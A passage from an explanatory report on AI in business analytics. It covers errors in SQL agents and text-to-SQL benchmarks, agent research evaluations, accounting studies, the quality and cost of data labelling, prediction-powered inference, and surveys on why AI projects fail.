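| Spring | $100,000 | $60,000 | $10,000 | 30% |
| Summer, correct | $100,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | 25% |
| Summer, from the query | $150,000 | $90,000 | $15,000 | 30% |

The query returns a margin of 30%, which looks right because margin was also 30% in spring. It doesn't return revenue, where anyone would notice a 50% jump that never happened. The agent should have added up the delivery costs for each order before joining the tables. A program could catch the error without a person by comparing the query's revenue with the company's accounts.

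A program can't settle the definition of margin so easily. If the finance department excludes delivery costs, margin stays at 40% in both quarters.

### Scores on database questions

BIRD and Spider 2.0 are two widely used tests of query writing. Both give the AI a database and a question in ordinary language. BIRD measures execution accuracy. Software runs the AI's query and a reference query written by a person, and the AI scores a point if the results match. Spider 2.0 is harder, and its databases come from real applications and often have more than 1,000 columns. *Spider 2.0*, the paper that introduced the test, reports that an agent using OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, solved 21.3% of its tasks, compared with 73.0% on BIRD.

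Scores have since risen sharply. At the end of May 2026, the best agent on the leaderboard at XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, the test's official site, scored 90.31% on a version with 547 questions. Much of the improvement came from the software around the model. With the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, XLANG Lab's own basic agent scored 25.78%, while agents from the companies Chat2DB and Meituan scored 38.39% and 61.43%. Engineers built that software once, and the gains didn't require anyone to review each query.

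The leaderboard has no human entry, so the 90% score can't be compared with what a good analyst would score. It may also overstate how well the agent would do on a company's own database. XLANG Lab published the answers so that developers could score their own systems, and developers could have used them to tune their agents to these questions.

### Mistakes in the reference answers

The reference answers are often wrong as well. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, used an AI agent to look for mistakes in them. Human SQL experts then judged each case it flagged and searched for similar mistakes elsewhere. They found faults in 52.8% of 498 BIRD questions and in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0 questions whose reference queries were public.

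Some of these faults are ambiguous questions rather than wrong queries, but the most common kind came from misunderstanding the data. In four of the Spider 2.0 questions, the reference query counted rows more than once, much as the margin query above did. In four others, it left out nearly everything that happened on the last day of the period, because the database treated the end date as midnight at the start of that day.

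An agent that was always right could therefore have scored as low as 37% on the audited Spider 2.0 questions. The audit used the August 2025 answer key, which XLANG Lab updated that October. If many of the key's mistakes remained after the update, an agent could reach 90% only by reproducing some of them.

Jin and Zhu also checked a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, corrected the 48 that needed it, and scored 16 agents before and after the corrections. The score of one agent, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to joint first, while the previous leader fell to seventh. Gaps of a few points mean little with only 100 questions, but a company that chose software from the original ranking could easily have picked a worse agent.

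A flawed query can also be scored as correct on execution accuracy. To answer one BIRD question, a query must find the slowest third lap in a motor race from lap times stored as text. A computer sorts text by comparing the first characters, so it puts "11:00" before "2:00". The reference query sorted the times this way, but the original data never exposed the mistake, so Jin and Zhu added a lap of just over 11 minutes. At a company, a query like this could give the right answer for years before an unusual value made it fail.

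People wrote all these reference answers. For BIRD, annotators even worked independently and experts reviewed the results. The audit is therefore a rough substitute for the missing human baseline, at least for people writing queries on unfamiliar databases. An analyst who has used the same database for years would presumably make fewer mistakes.

### Analyses with several steps

Some business questions, such as those about margin, take more than one query. DABstep, a test from the payments company Adyen and the AI platform Hugging Face, has about 450 questions that require an agent to combine data with written documents. Easy questions require one file and hard ones require several, according to sysdesign-wiki's *DABStep*. Each question has one correct answer (a few words, a number or a list), and software checks for a nearly exact match, according to Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard*. Agents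 may submit their reasoning but don't have to, so an agent that reaches the right answer by a bad method gets full marks.

Adyen's *Data Agent Benchmark for Multi-step Reasoning (DABstep)* reports that the best agents scored 16% when the test came out in 2025. Wizwand's *Data Analysis on DABStep hard*, a page that collects test results, lists a January 2026 score of 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the hard questions. It also lists GPT-5 at 28% and its successor GPT-5.1 at 13%, so the scores may depend as much on how the testers set up each model as on its ability. These models are all far behind those of late 2026. By August 2026, Adyen had stopped validating new results and announced a second version of the test.

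Newer tests cover more of the analyst's job. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 210 tasks, from turning raw data into usable tables to drawing conclusions for a decision. *DSAgentBench* (August 2026) tests agents on whole data science projects carried out on a computer, and its results show that they fall substantially short of what such projects require.

*Evals for Data Agents* (Husain, 2026) describes another test, the Data Agent Benchmark, which spreads the data for each question over at least two database systems and writes the code for the same customer or product differently in each. Agents usually found the right data. They failed mainly because they planned the analysis badly or carried it out wrongly, and they sometimes kept to a plan that the data contradicted. On the margin question, such an agent might decide at the start that discounts were to blame and keep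 analysing them after finding that prices hadn't changed. A reviewer who reads the plan could catch this sooner than one who checks only the final figure, although the marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study often missed such flaws even when they could see the method.

Scores on these tests don't reliably predict how well agents will perform at work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate agents' abilities because they favour tasks that can be specified precisely and graded automatically. For example, software can grade an answer to "By how many points did margin fall?" but can't grade an explanation of why it fell in the same way.

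### What a definition is worth

*Building a better data agent benchmark*, from the data software company dbt Labs, gives the example of the word "account", which can mean one thing to the marketing team, another to sales and a third to engineering. An agent can write a technically correct query that uses the wrong meaning. The problem is real, though dbt Labs has an interest in it because its products help customers organise their data.

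BIRD shows both the value of human definitions and their limits. Many of its questions come with a note from the person who wrote them. In one note, "state special schools" are those with the code 31 in a certain column, which an agent could hardly guess. The same note wrongly treats grades 1 to 12 as "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. Jin and Zhu had to correct 17 notes in the sample of 100 questions. Human definitions are likely to be most useful when they exist only inside the company, like the code. Current models can already define K-12, and a careless note could lead them away from the right answer.

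A company can write down most of these definitions once. Where it hasn't, the agent can calculate the result under each plausible meaning and ask a person only when the results differ. In the shop's case, one definition gives a five-point fall and the other gives none, so the agent should ask. A manager could answer in seconds, which is much less work than checking the SQL.

To measure how much this helps, researchers would need to give the same agent the same business questions under three conditions: alone, with written definitions, and with permission to ask questions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), an experiment on AI research, gives some indication of the benefit. AI models chose experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent carried them out. Efficiency was the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing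 time the model needed to reach it. A model that takes 10 hours where the expert took 20 has an efficiency of 2.

Four of the tasks had a second version in which the model was not told how its work would be scored. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models were therefore roughly twice as efficient when success was clearly defined, but with only four tasks, neither difference was statistically significant. Both models built their own tests to make up for the missing definition. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the real test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly.

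Corrections, like definitions, can help. In the classroom ordering game, participants improved on the language model partly by noticing lost deliveries that it had missed. Unlike a correction, which fixes one result, a good definition improves every later answer that depends on it.

### Accountants with AI software

The best workplace evidence on generative AI in this kind of work comes from accounting. For *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie worked with a company whose software classifies transactions, records accruals (income earned and costs incurred before any cash moves) and reconciles accounts. They analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms and surveyed 277 accountants.

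Accountants who used generative AI supported 55% more clients a week, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. They also moved about 8.5% of their time, or nearly three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to work such as talking to clients and checking quality. Firms that used the software closed their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner, and their ledgers were 12% more detailed.

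These firms chose to use AI, so they may already have been better run or growing faster. The software reached firms at different times, so researchers can compare early adopters with firms still waiting, but this only partly solves the problem. Choi and Xie acknowledge this in their trial registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), which plans to assign 50 accountants at random to work with AI and 50 without. The survey has a similar weakness. Nearly all the respondents used the partner company's software, as the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025) notes, and they may be keener on such tools than other accountants.

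None of the main outcomes measures whether the accounts contained fewer mistakes, since a ledger can be detailed and finished early but still have a payment in the wrong category. In the survey, 62% of accountants said they worried about errors in AI-generated reports. But accountants still tended to follow the AI when it was uncertain and suggested conflicting categories.

The software shows a confidence level for each suggestion, and senior accountants were more likely to step in when that level dropped. Stanford GSB, the business school where Choi works, reports that junior staff more often accepted suggestions flagged as uncertain and gained less from using the software. A company therefore gains little by sending uncertain items to a person who will simply accept them. But senior and junior accountants may also handle different clients, which could explain part of the gap.

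The study has no results for the software working alone, so it can support augmentation but not synergy. The software has probably improved since the study.

### Whether interpretation needs a person

TasteVal is the strongest evidence against the common view that AI can write queries but a person must always interpret the results, because its tasks consisted largely of deciding what a result meant and what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of eight open-ended tasks, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

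The tasks were all in AI research, and Jaffe and Sherburn designed them to be easy to score. They also gave the model the problem to solve, so the test doesn't measure whether AI can tell which questions are worth asking.

The models were also weak at telling real improvements from random variation, which matters for business analysis. The strongest experts first ran the same experiment twice to measure how much the results varied, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. An analyst with the same habit might confidently explain a fall in margin from 30.2% to 29.8%, even if margin moves by a point in most quarters for no particular reason. A company could reduce this risk by having software report the normal variation next to every change.

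Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

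Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by the journal *Nature*, gives the scores as 2 and 1 out of 6. The AI system settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. It also reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. An analyst who made these mistakes would be little help in finding out why margin fell.

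Two papers are a very small sample, and an author who has already answered a question may judge a different approach harshly. The system also used Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 for efficiency in TasteVal, lower than the experts. The newer Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as efficient on that measure, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with better models.

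Other tests from 2026 also found AI weak at open-ended research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents 15 unsolved problems chosen by scientists, and none of the 135 resulting papers met all three conditions for success. Many failed because their numbers contradicted the agents' own records, an error that software could detect without interpreting anything. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new training method as good as one that researchers had recently invented. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gains. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. However, this test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which proposal would succeed.

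These results are good evidence that a gap exists, but not that it is growing. Showing that would require scores on open-ended tasks from several generations of models, and pass-or-fail results make such a trend hard to see. The forum post *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models released over three years were given the same research task. They improved steadily, which a pass mark would have hidden. TasteVal also provides some limited evidence against a widening gap. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, the older and newer models lost a similar proportion of their efficiency. If newer models had improved mainly at tasks with a visible score, the newer one should have lost more.

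Business questions often contain parts of both kinds. If split orders caused the shop's margin to fall, orders sent in one parcel should still have a margin of 30% and those sent in two should have 20%. An agent can check this in a minute, and a person's opinion would add little. Explaining why customers bought less of a product would be much harder, because the shop can't rerun the quarter with a different price or without a competitor's sale. A person may also have private information here, such as a supplier's remark about a rival's plans, which the company could pass on to the agent.

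The manager also has to decide what to do about the extra parcels, which cost $5,000 a quarter. They may be worth the money if the second warehouse delivers orders sooner and more customers buy again. An agent can estimate how many will, but the shop's owners have to decide how long they are willing to accept a lower margin.

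## Evidence on human data labelling

Vendors say people have to label data as well as check and interpret an AI system's output. How much labelling a company needs depends mainly on where its labels come from. Business records, such as past sales and loan repayments, supply many of them. Other labels require judgment, such as the topic of a complaint or whether an invoice looks suspicious. A person or an AI model has to read the complaint or invoice to assign these.

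Much forecasting and scoring therefore needs few hand-made labels. For instance, the neural network that rated loans for the German savings bank was trained on past loans whose outcomes were already on file. But the recorded outcome may not be what a company wants to predict.

### When records mislead

When stock runs out, recorded sales fall short of demand, as in the cold remedy example, and a forecast based on them can lead to further shortages. In *FreshRetailNet-50K*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured stockouts using hourly data on 863 perishable products at 898 stores from the Chinese online grocer Dingdong. Fewer than 2% of products were usually out of stock after the morning delivery, but the share reached 26% by 8 p.m.

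The warehouse system recorded these shortages, so nobody had to label them. Wang and colleagues used one model to estimate what customers would have bought during the shortages, then trained a forecasting model on the result. Forecasts from a model trained on raw sales had been 7.4% too low. With the correction, they were 0.6% to 2.8% too high, depending on the method, and the average error fell from about 32% to between 29% and 30%. The correction did not improve accuracy for slow-selling products. The researchers could test the forecasts only when the product was in stock, because true demand is unknown at other times. In a simulation, *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) found that a similar correction reduced lost sales even with less money invested in stock.

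Loan records show repayment outcomes only for applicants who received loans. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem of selective labels, where past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. *Hidden Tails* (2026) analyses 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Only 53,367 became loans with a known outcome, all of them to applicants with a credit score of at least 660. People with lower scores made 46% of the applications, and the labels contain no direct evidence of how they would have repaid.

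Human annotators can't know whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid. They can only predict it from the application, as the model does. Lenders can instead estimate the missing outcomes statistically, a method called reject inference. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) tested this with data from Monedo, a lender where three of them had worked. Monedo had approved some loans at random, so the researchers could see how a representative group of applicants repaid.

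Only four of the nine correction methods tested did better overall than ignoring rejected applicants. Among the loans a lender would accept, the best method lowered the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%, while assuming that every rejected applicant would have defaulted raised it to 31.4%.

Selective labels did more damage when Kozodoi and colleagues used them to test a model. In a simulation, a lender that tested its model on previously accepted applicants would have expected 1.4% of its new loans to go bad, but the true figure was 21%. The researchers developed a better way to estimate the share of bad loans, and calculated that using this estimate to decide how many applicants to accept could raise profit by about 8%.

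Statistical corrections have limits, though. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a German bank's 9,780 applications, of which the bank accepted 4,000, and concludes that the data cannot identify the quantity that an earlier correction was meant to estimate. The surest remedy is to approve a small random sample of applicants and accept the losses from bad loans as the cost of the missing labels, in place of annotators' wages.

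### How far annotators agree

When a label requires judgment, a company can have two people label the same items and see how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading if one label is rare. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 messages and each marks 100 as complaints. Even if they never mark the same message, they agree on the 800 that neither marked, which gives 80% agreement.

| | Second annotator: complaint | Second annotator: other | Total |
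|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: complaint | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| First annotator: other | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 900 messages, or 90%. But two people who each marked 10% of messages at random would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. κ is low because when one annotator labelled a message a complaint, the other agreed only half the time. How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. Both annotators would report that 10% of messages are complaints, which may be enough for a monthly report. If the company wants to pass every complaint to a specialist team, half the messages the team receives would depend on which annotator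 did the labelling.

The same thing happens with real data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) themselves labelled texts from 14 political science studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of annotators. They agreed 90% of the time on whether a text was about commercial issues, which few were, but alpha was only 0.37. They agreed 88% of the time on whether a text was about fiscal policy, yet alpha was 0.73.

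Neither measure detects shared mistakes. Two annotators who both believe that a request for a refund is never a complaint will agree perfectly on those requests.

Low agreement can also come from poor instructions. On one of the 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and added rules for mixed cases, and alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. This probably overstates the gain, because the three of them had written the new rules and seen the texts before. But several language models without that advantage also agreed with them much more under the new rules. A company whose annotators can't agree whether "Where is my parcel?" is a complaint should settle that question before paying for more labels.

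### Wrong labels and what they do

Even well-known datasets contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used software to flag doubtful labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. In the two image datasets the paper examined further, correcting the errors did not change how the models ranked. Faults were far more common in the reference answers for database questions, and correcting them changed the ranking of AI agents. A company choosing between models that score within a few points of each other should therefore check the test labels first.

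A small error rate can make many of the labels for a rare category wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoices are fraudulent. An annotator marks all 100 correctly but also marks 1% of the honest invoices, or 99, as fraud. The labels are 99% accurate, yet about half of the invoices labelled as fraud are honest, and a model trained on them would learn a badly distorted pattern of fraud.

The direction of errors also matters. If annotators make random mistakes, a model with enough examples can often still learn the right pattern. But sales recorded during shortages can only match or understate demand, so adding more of these records would leave the forecasts biased.

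### People and language models as annotators

Gilardi and colleagues found in 2023 that early language models matched reference labels more often than crowd workers did (cited in Nakamura et al.). People had set those reference labels, so the study could not have shown a model doing better than the people who set them.

Nakamura and colleagues avoided this problem by not assuming that anyone's labels were correct. They compared how well 13 language models agreed with three researchers and how well the researchers agreed with each other. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61. All the models except the oldest had alphas of 0.47 to 0.64 with the researchers. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same models' alphas with them were 0.29 to 0.44. The models also tended to disagree about the same texts as the people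 did. The 165 crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

The comparison may slightly favour the models. The researchers had no practice round and never discussed difficult cases, so a trained team would probably have agreed more. A language model also helped write the instructions. Still, the results are good evidence that a company gains little by replacing a current model with untrained annotators.

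Experiments with reference answers have more varied results. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), 73 people and more than 40 language model configurations decided whether "they" referred to one person or several in 174 hard examples from Reddit. Against the study's own gold-standard labels, the best model was 94.5% accurate, the people's majority vote 86.2%, and the best individual 95.7%. Because the best model was picked after the scores were known, its accuracy overstates what a company should expect from a configuration chosen in advance. People's reasoning on the hardest cases also revealed inconsistencies in the study's categories.

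Models did worse in *Universal NER v2* (2026), which tested them against human labels on marking named entities, such as people and places, in many languages. On Hebrew and Korean texts, the three models marked 30% to 60% fewer entities than people did. The researchers deliberately gave the models the human annotators' guidelines without adapting them, so better instructions might narrow the gap. They also suggest using the models to find mistakes in the human labels.

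A company can have a model label everything first and a person check the labels. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports that this cut annotation time by about 65%. Agreement between the best model and people was 0.794, compared with 0.872 between people. But a checker may accept the model's mistakes, as many participants did in the labelling experiment with 2,784 people. To see whether this is happening, the company can have someone label a few of the same items without seeing the model's labels.

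### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

Companies often label messages to compare groups or periods, and a model that labels most messages correctly can still get the comparison wrong. Suppose 10% of messages are complaints both before and after a price rise. The model recognises 90% of the earlier complaints but only 70% of the later ones, because customers have become sarcastic about the new prices. If it makes no other mistakes, its labels will show complaints falling from 9% of messages to 7%, even though the true share stayed at 10%.

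In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Treating the human labels as correct, they found that the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses and small models for half. The most common error was missing a real difference. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion.

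The 31% figure is probably too high for a company using AI in late 2026. The models are at least a year old, and errors were most common where the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. A second team of human annotators would presumably have reversed some of those results too. Still, good average accuracy does not guarantee that errors are equally common in every group.

The researchers also found that using just 100 human labels and no AI labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and AI labels were mixed without correction. However, an analysis with so few labels misses many real differences.

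### Choosing which cases people label

A company that can afford only a few human labels can use active learning to choose the items that will improve the model most. People label a small first batch, and the model trains on it and makes predictions for the remaining items. People then label the items with the least certain predictions, and the process repeats. If the model gives three messages a 99%, a 52% and a 3% chance of being complaints, a person should label the second.

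Disagreement between language models can serve as a substitute for a confidence score. In the seven tasks where Nakamura and colleagues agreed most with one another, two models picked at random disagreed about 8% of the time on texts that the three researchers had labelled unanimously, and 25% of the time on texts that had divided them. Nakamura and colleagues recommend sending texts on which models disagree to people, mainly to find out where the instructions are unclear.

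Like intervention by exception, active learning misses items that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Some uncertain items are also truly ambiguous, and one more human label for them improves the model little.

Savings are hard to predict as well. In the survey *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025), specialists in language processing said they expect active learning to remain useful. But they reported the same three obstacles that a survey had found more than 15 years earlier: complicated set-up, uncertain savings and inadequate tools. The uncertainty is understandable, because a company that uses active learning never sees how many labels it would have needed without it.

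The items that people label this way are also a poor basis for statistics. If 60% of the most uncertain messages are complaints, the share among all messages may be different. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) deal with this by selecting items at random, giving uncertain ones a higher chance, and weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. A message with a 50% chance counts as two messages, and one with a 5% chance counts as 20.

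### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines AI labels for every item with human labels for a small sample. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its 10,000 messages are complaints. An AI model marks 30% of them. People then read a random sample of 500, of which the AI had also marked 30%, and find that 26% are complaints. The corrected estimate is

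AI's share of all messages + (people's share of the sample − AI's share of the sample)

= 30% + (26% − 30%) = 26%

The AI added precision to the 26% that people had already found by themselves. Suppose the labels in the sample of 500 were as follows.

| | People: complaint | People: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: complaint | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| AI: other | 10 | 340 | 350 |
| Total | 130 | 370 | 500 |

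With the human labels alone, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points, because the sample might happen to contain unusually many or few complaints. The AI's labels help to detect this. If the AI had marked 33% of the sample as complaints but only 30% of all messages, the sample would probably contain too many complaints, and the formula would lower the estimate to 23%.

The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the messages on which the AI and the people disagree. There are only 40 of those in the sample, so the margin of error falls to about 2.5 points. Without the AI, people would have had to read more than 1,000 messages to get the same precision. The AI's labels alone would give 30% with a margin of less than one point, which looks precise but is wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, found that intervals based on uncorrected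 AI labels missed the true value in all of its applications.

The general formula multiplies both of the AI's shares by a weight λ:

λ × AI's share of all messages + (people's share of the sample − λ × AI's share of the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the AI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the AI is biased, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from human labels alone.

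The more closely the AI's labels follow people's, the fewer human labels a company needs. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the number needed falls by roughly R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. An AI that labelled messages at random would therefore not reduce the number. In the example, R² is about 0.65, so with the best λ the company needs about 65% fewer human labels.

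The method corrects the total, but it doesn't identify which of the 3,000 messages the AI marked as complaints were marked wrongly. It also needs a random sample, and a new one whenever the model or the messages change. Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections and found that they reduced false positives to the expected level but could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This is partly because a corrected estimate has a wider, more accurate margin of error. A few hundred human labels may be enough to estimate the overall share of complaints but far too few to detect a one-point change.

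All of this assumes that the human labels are correct. When either label is defensible, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If people marked 130 of the 500 messages as complaints, and 25 of the 500 are ambiguous, including 15 of those marked as complaints, then between 115 and 140 messages are complaints, or 23% to 28%.

### Who labels data now

About 200,000 people in the United States earned money from data annotation in 2024, and another 9,000 had full-time jobs in the industry, according to Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025). Many of the 200,000 are contractors who take on tasks as they come up, so the figure is a headcount, not a count of full-time jobs. The figure relies on data from Scale AI, a leading company in the industry. Of 914 annotators surveyed on Scale's platform, 84% had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly all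 had other work or studies.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, found much harsher conditions. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for this time. Neither survey represents the whole workforce, since one reached only users of a single platform and the other was small.

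*Data Work in Egypt* (2026) surveyed more than 600 workers and found that three in four depended on data work platforms to pay their bills, although they spent an average of only 12.3 hours a week on them. About 60% had a science or technical degree.

Platforms are now recruiting more specialists, because AI can do much of the simple labelling. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) takes the $400 figure from job advertisements, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes coders, lawyers and investment bankers earning $150 an hour or more. In finance and accounting, the field closest to business analytics, median advertised rates in early December 2026 ranged from $18 an hour on one platform to $180 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*.

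Advertised rates are a poor guide to what people earn, because the work is irregular. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each per day, which is less than one hour's pay at $150 an hour.

Not all professionals earn a premium. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) uses data from the platform micro1 on over 1,000 professionals. Those with the hardest tasks and scarcest qualifications earned 35% to 50% more per hour than in their main job, while those with routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. For *An AI job boom?* (2026), Yang interviewed ten workers in China and Australia. Specialist tasks could pay A$400 to A$800 an hour but were rare, and most interviewees did general labelling for as little as A$6 a day. All ten reported getting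 less work as AI improved, and the remaining tasks were harder.

The advertisements and interviews are better evidence that specialist labelling exists than of how many people do it. Much of this work goes into training general AI models, so high demand for lawyers and bankers doesn't mean that a retailer needs them to sort its complaints. The retailer's own customer service staff probably know better what counts as a complaint there.

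Working conditions also affect the quality of the labels a company buys. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of workers said they regularly received tasks for which they had too little training. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. Before relying on such labels, a company can have its own staff relabel a random sample and calculate kappa.

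## Surveys on why AI projects succeed or fail

The experiments and records described so far measure particular tasks, such as setting a price or approving a loan. Surveys cover whole companies, and can include far more of them than an experiment can. People who say that human skill decides whether AI succeeds often cite these surveys. But the answers are mostly managers' opinions, and nobody chose at random which companies would hire better analysts or check more outputs.

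### Staff, structure and software

In *The role of the social and technical factors in creating business value*, Oesterreich, Anton and colleagues (2022) pooled 107 studies of big data analytics and company performance. They calculated the average correlation between each company feature and performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Feature of the company | Studies | Correlation with performance | 95% interval |
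|---|---|---|---|
| Human factors | 72 | 0.47 | 0.43 to 0.51 |
| Organisational structure | 14 | 0.47 | 0.37 to 0.55 |
| Descriptive analytics | 14 | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Predictive analytics | 63 | 0.45 | 0.40 to 0.49 |
| Prescriptive and autonomous analytics | 8 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |

Human factors here means staff with analytics skills and managers who can use the results to make good decisions. Organisational structure means a culture of using data and rules for handling and sharing it. Descriptive analytics reports what happened, predictive analytics forecasts what will happen, and prescriptive analytics recommends what to do. Autonomous analytics uses models that improve themselves with less help from analysts.

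Oesterreich and colleagues conclude that human and organisational factors play the "predominant role" and technology a minor one, but their numbers don't support such a strong contrast. Human factors account for about 22% of the variation in performance (0.47 squared) and predictive analytics for about 20%, and the intervals overlap. The technology that needs people least has the highest correlation with performance, although only eight studies measured it. The paper acknowledges this exception and suggests that the human side may become obsolete as analytics grows more sophisticated.

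More fundamentally, the correlation is evidence about the value of skilled staff, but hardly any evidence about whether they should check each output. A company whose excellent data scientists had built a pricing system that runs without human approval would still score highly on human factors. The search for studies also ended in March 2021, before companies had today's generative AI.

### When one manager rates both

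Many of the studies relied on companies' own reports of their performance. The same manager may well have rated both the analysts and the company's success, and an optimistic manager will tend to rate both highly.

Suppose each rating is the truth plus the manager's optimism. The true quality of the staff and the true performance of the company each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Optimism has a variance of v, is unrelated to the truth, and raises both ratings equally. The correlation between the two ratings is then

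(ρ + v) / (1 + v)

If the true correlation is 0.2 and v is 0.5, the ratings will have a correlation of 0.7 / 1.5 = 0.47, the same as the figure for human factors. With no true relationship, the ratings would still have a correlation of 0.33.

Nobody knows how large v was in these studies. Careless answers, by contrast, add random errors that weaken a correlation, so the true figure could in principle be higher than 0.47. But optimism would also raise managers' ratings of their software, which may partly explain why all five correlations are so similar.

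Pooling more studies doesn't remove a bias they share, such as managers rating everything generously. Oesterreich and colleagues calculate that it would take almost 74,000 further studies with no effect to make the result for human factors statistically insignificant. This addresses the worry that researchers left disappointing studies unpublished, but not the bias from generous ratings. The correlation could also arise because profitable companies can afford better analysts.

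### Two figures of 80%

For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers who build AI systems, all with at least five years' experience, about what goes wrong. Press reports usually lead with the study's statement that about 80% of AI projects fail, which TechSpot describes as twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND started from that figure and used the interviews to investigate why the rate was so high. Explanations from 65 people can't establish how many projects fail.

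The comparison with other IT projects depends on what counts as failure. According to INFORMS's *Why Data Science Projects Fail* (2024), the Standish Group, which has tracked IT projects for decades, found in 2020 that only 19% met all their goals for scope, time, budget and quality. By that standard, 81% of ordinary IT projects fail, so AI projects can't fail twice as often. The standard is also strict. If a project has a 66% chance of meeting each goal, and the four are independent, its chance of meeting all four is 19%.

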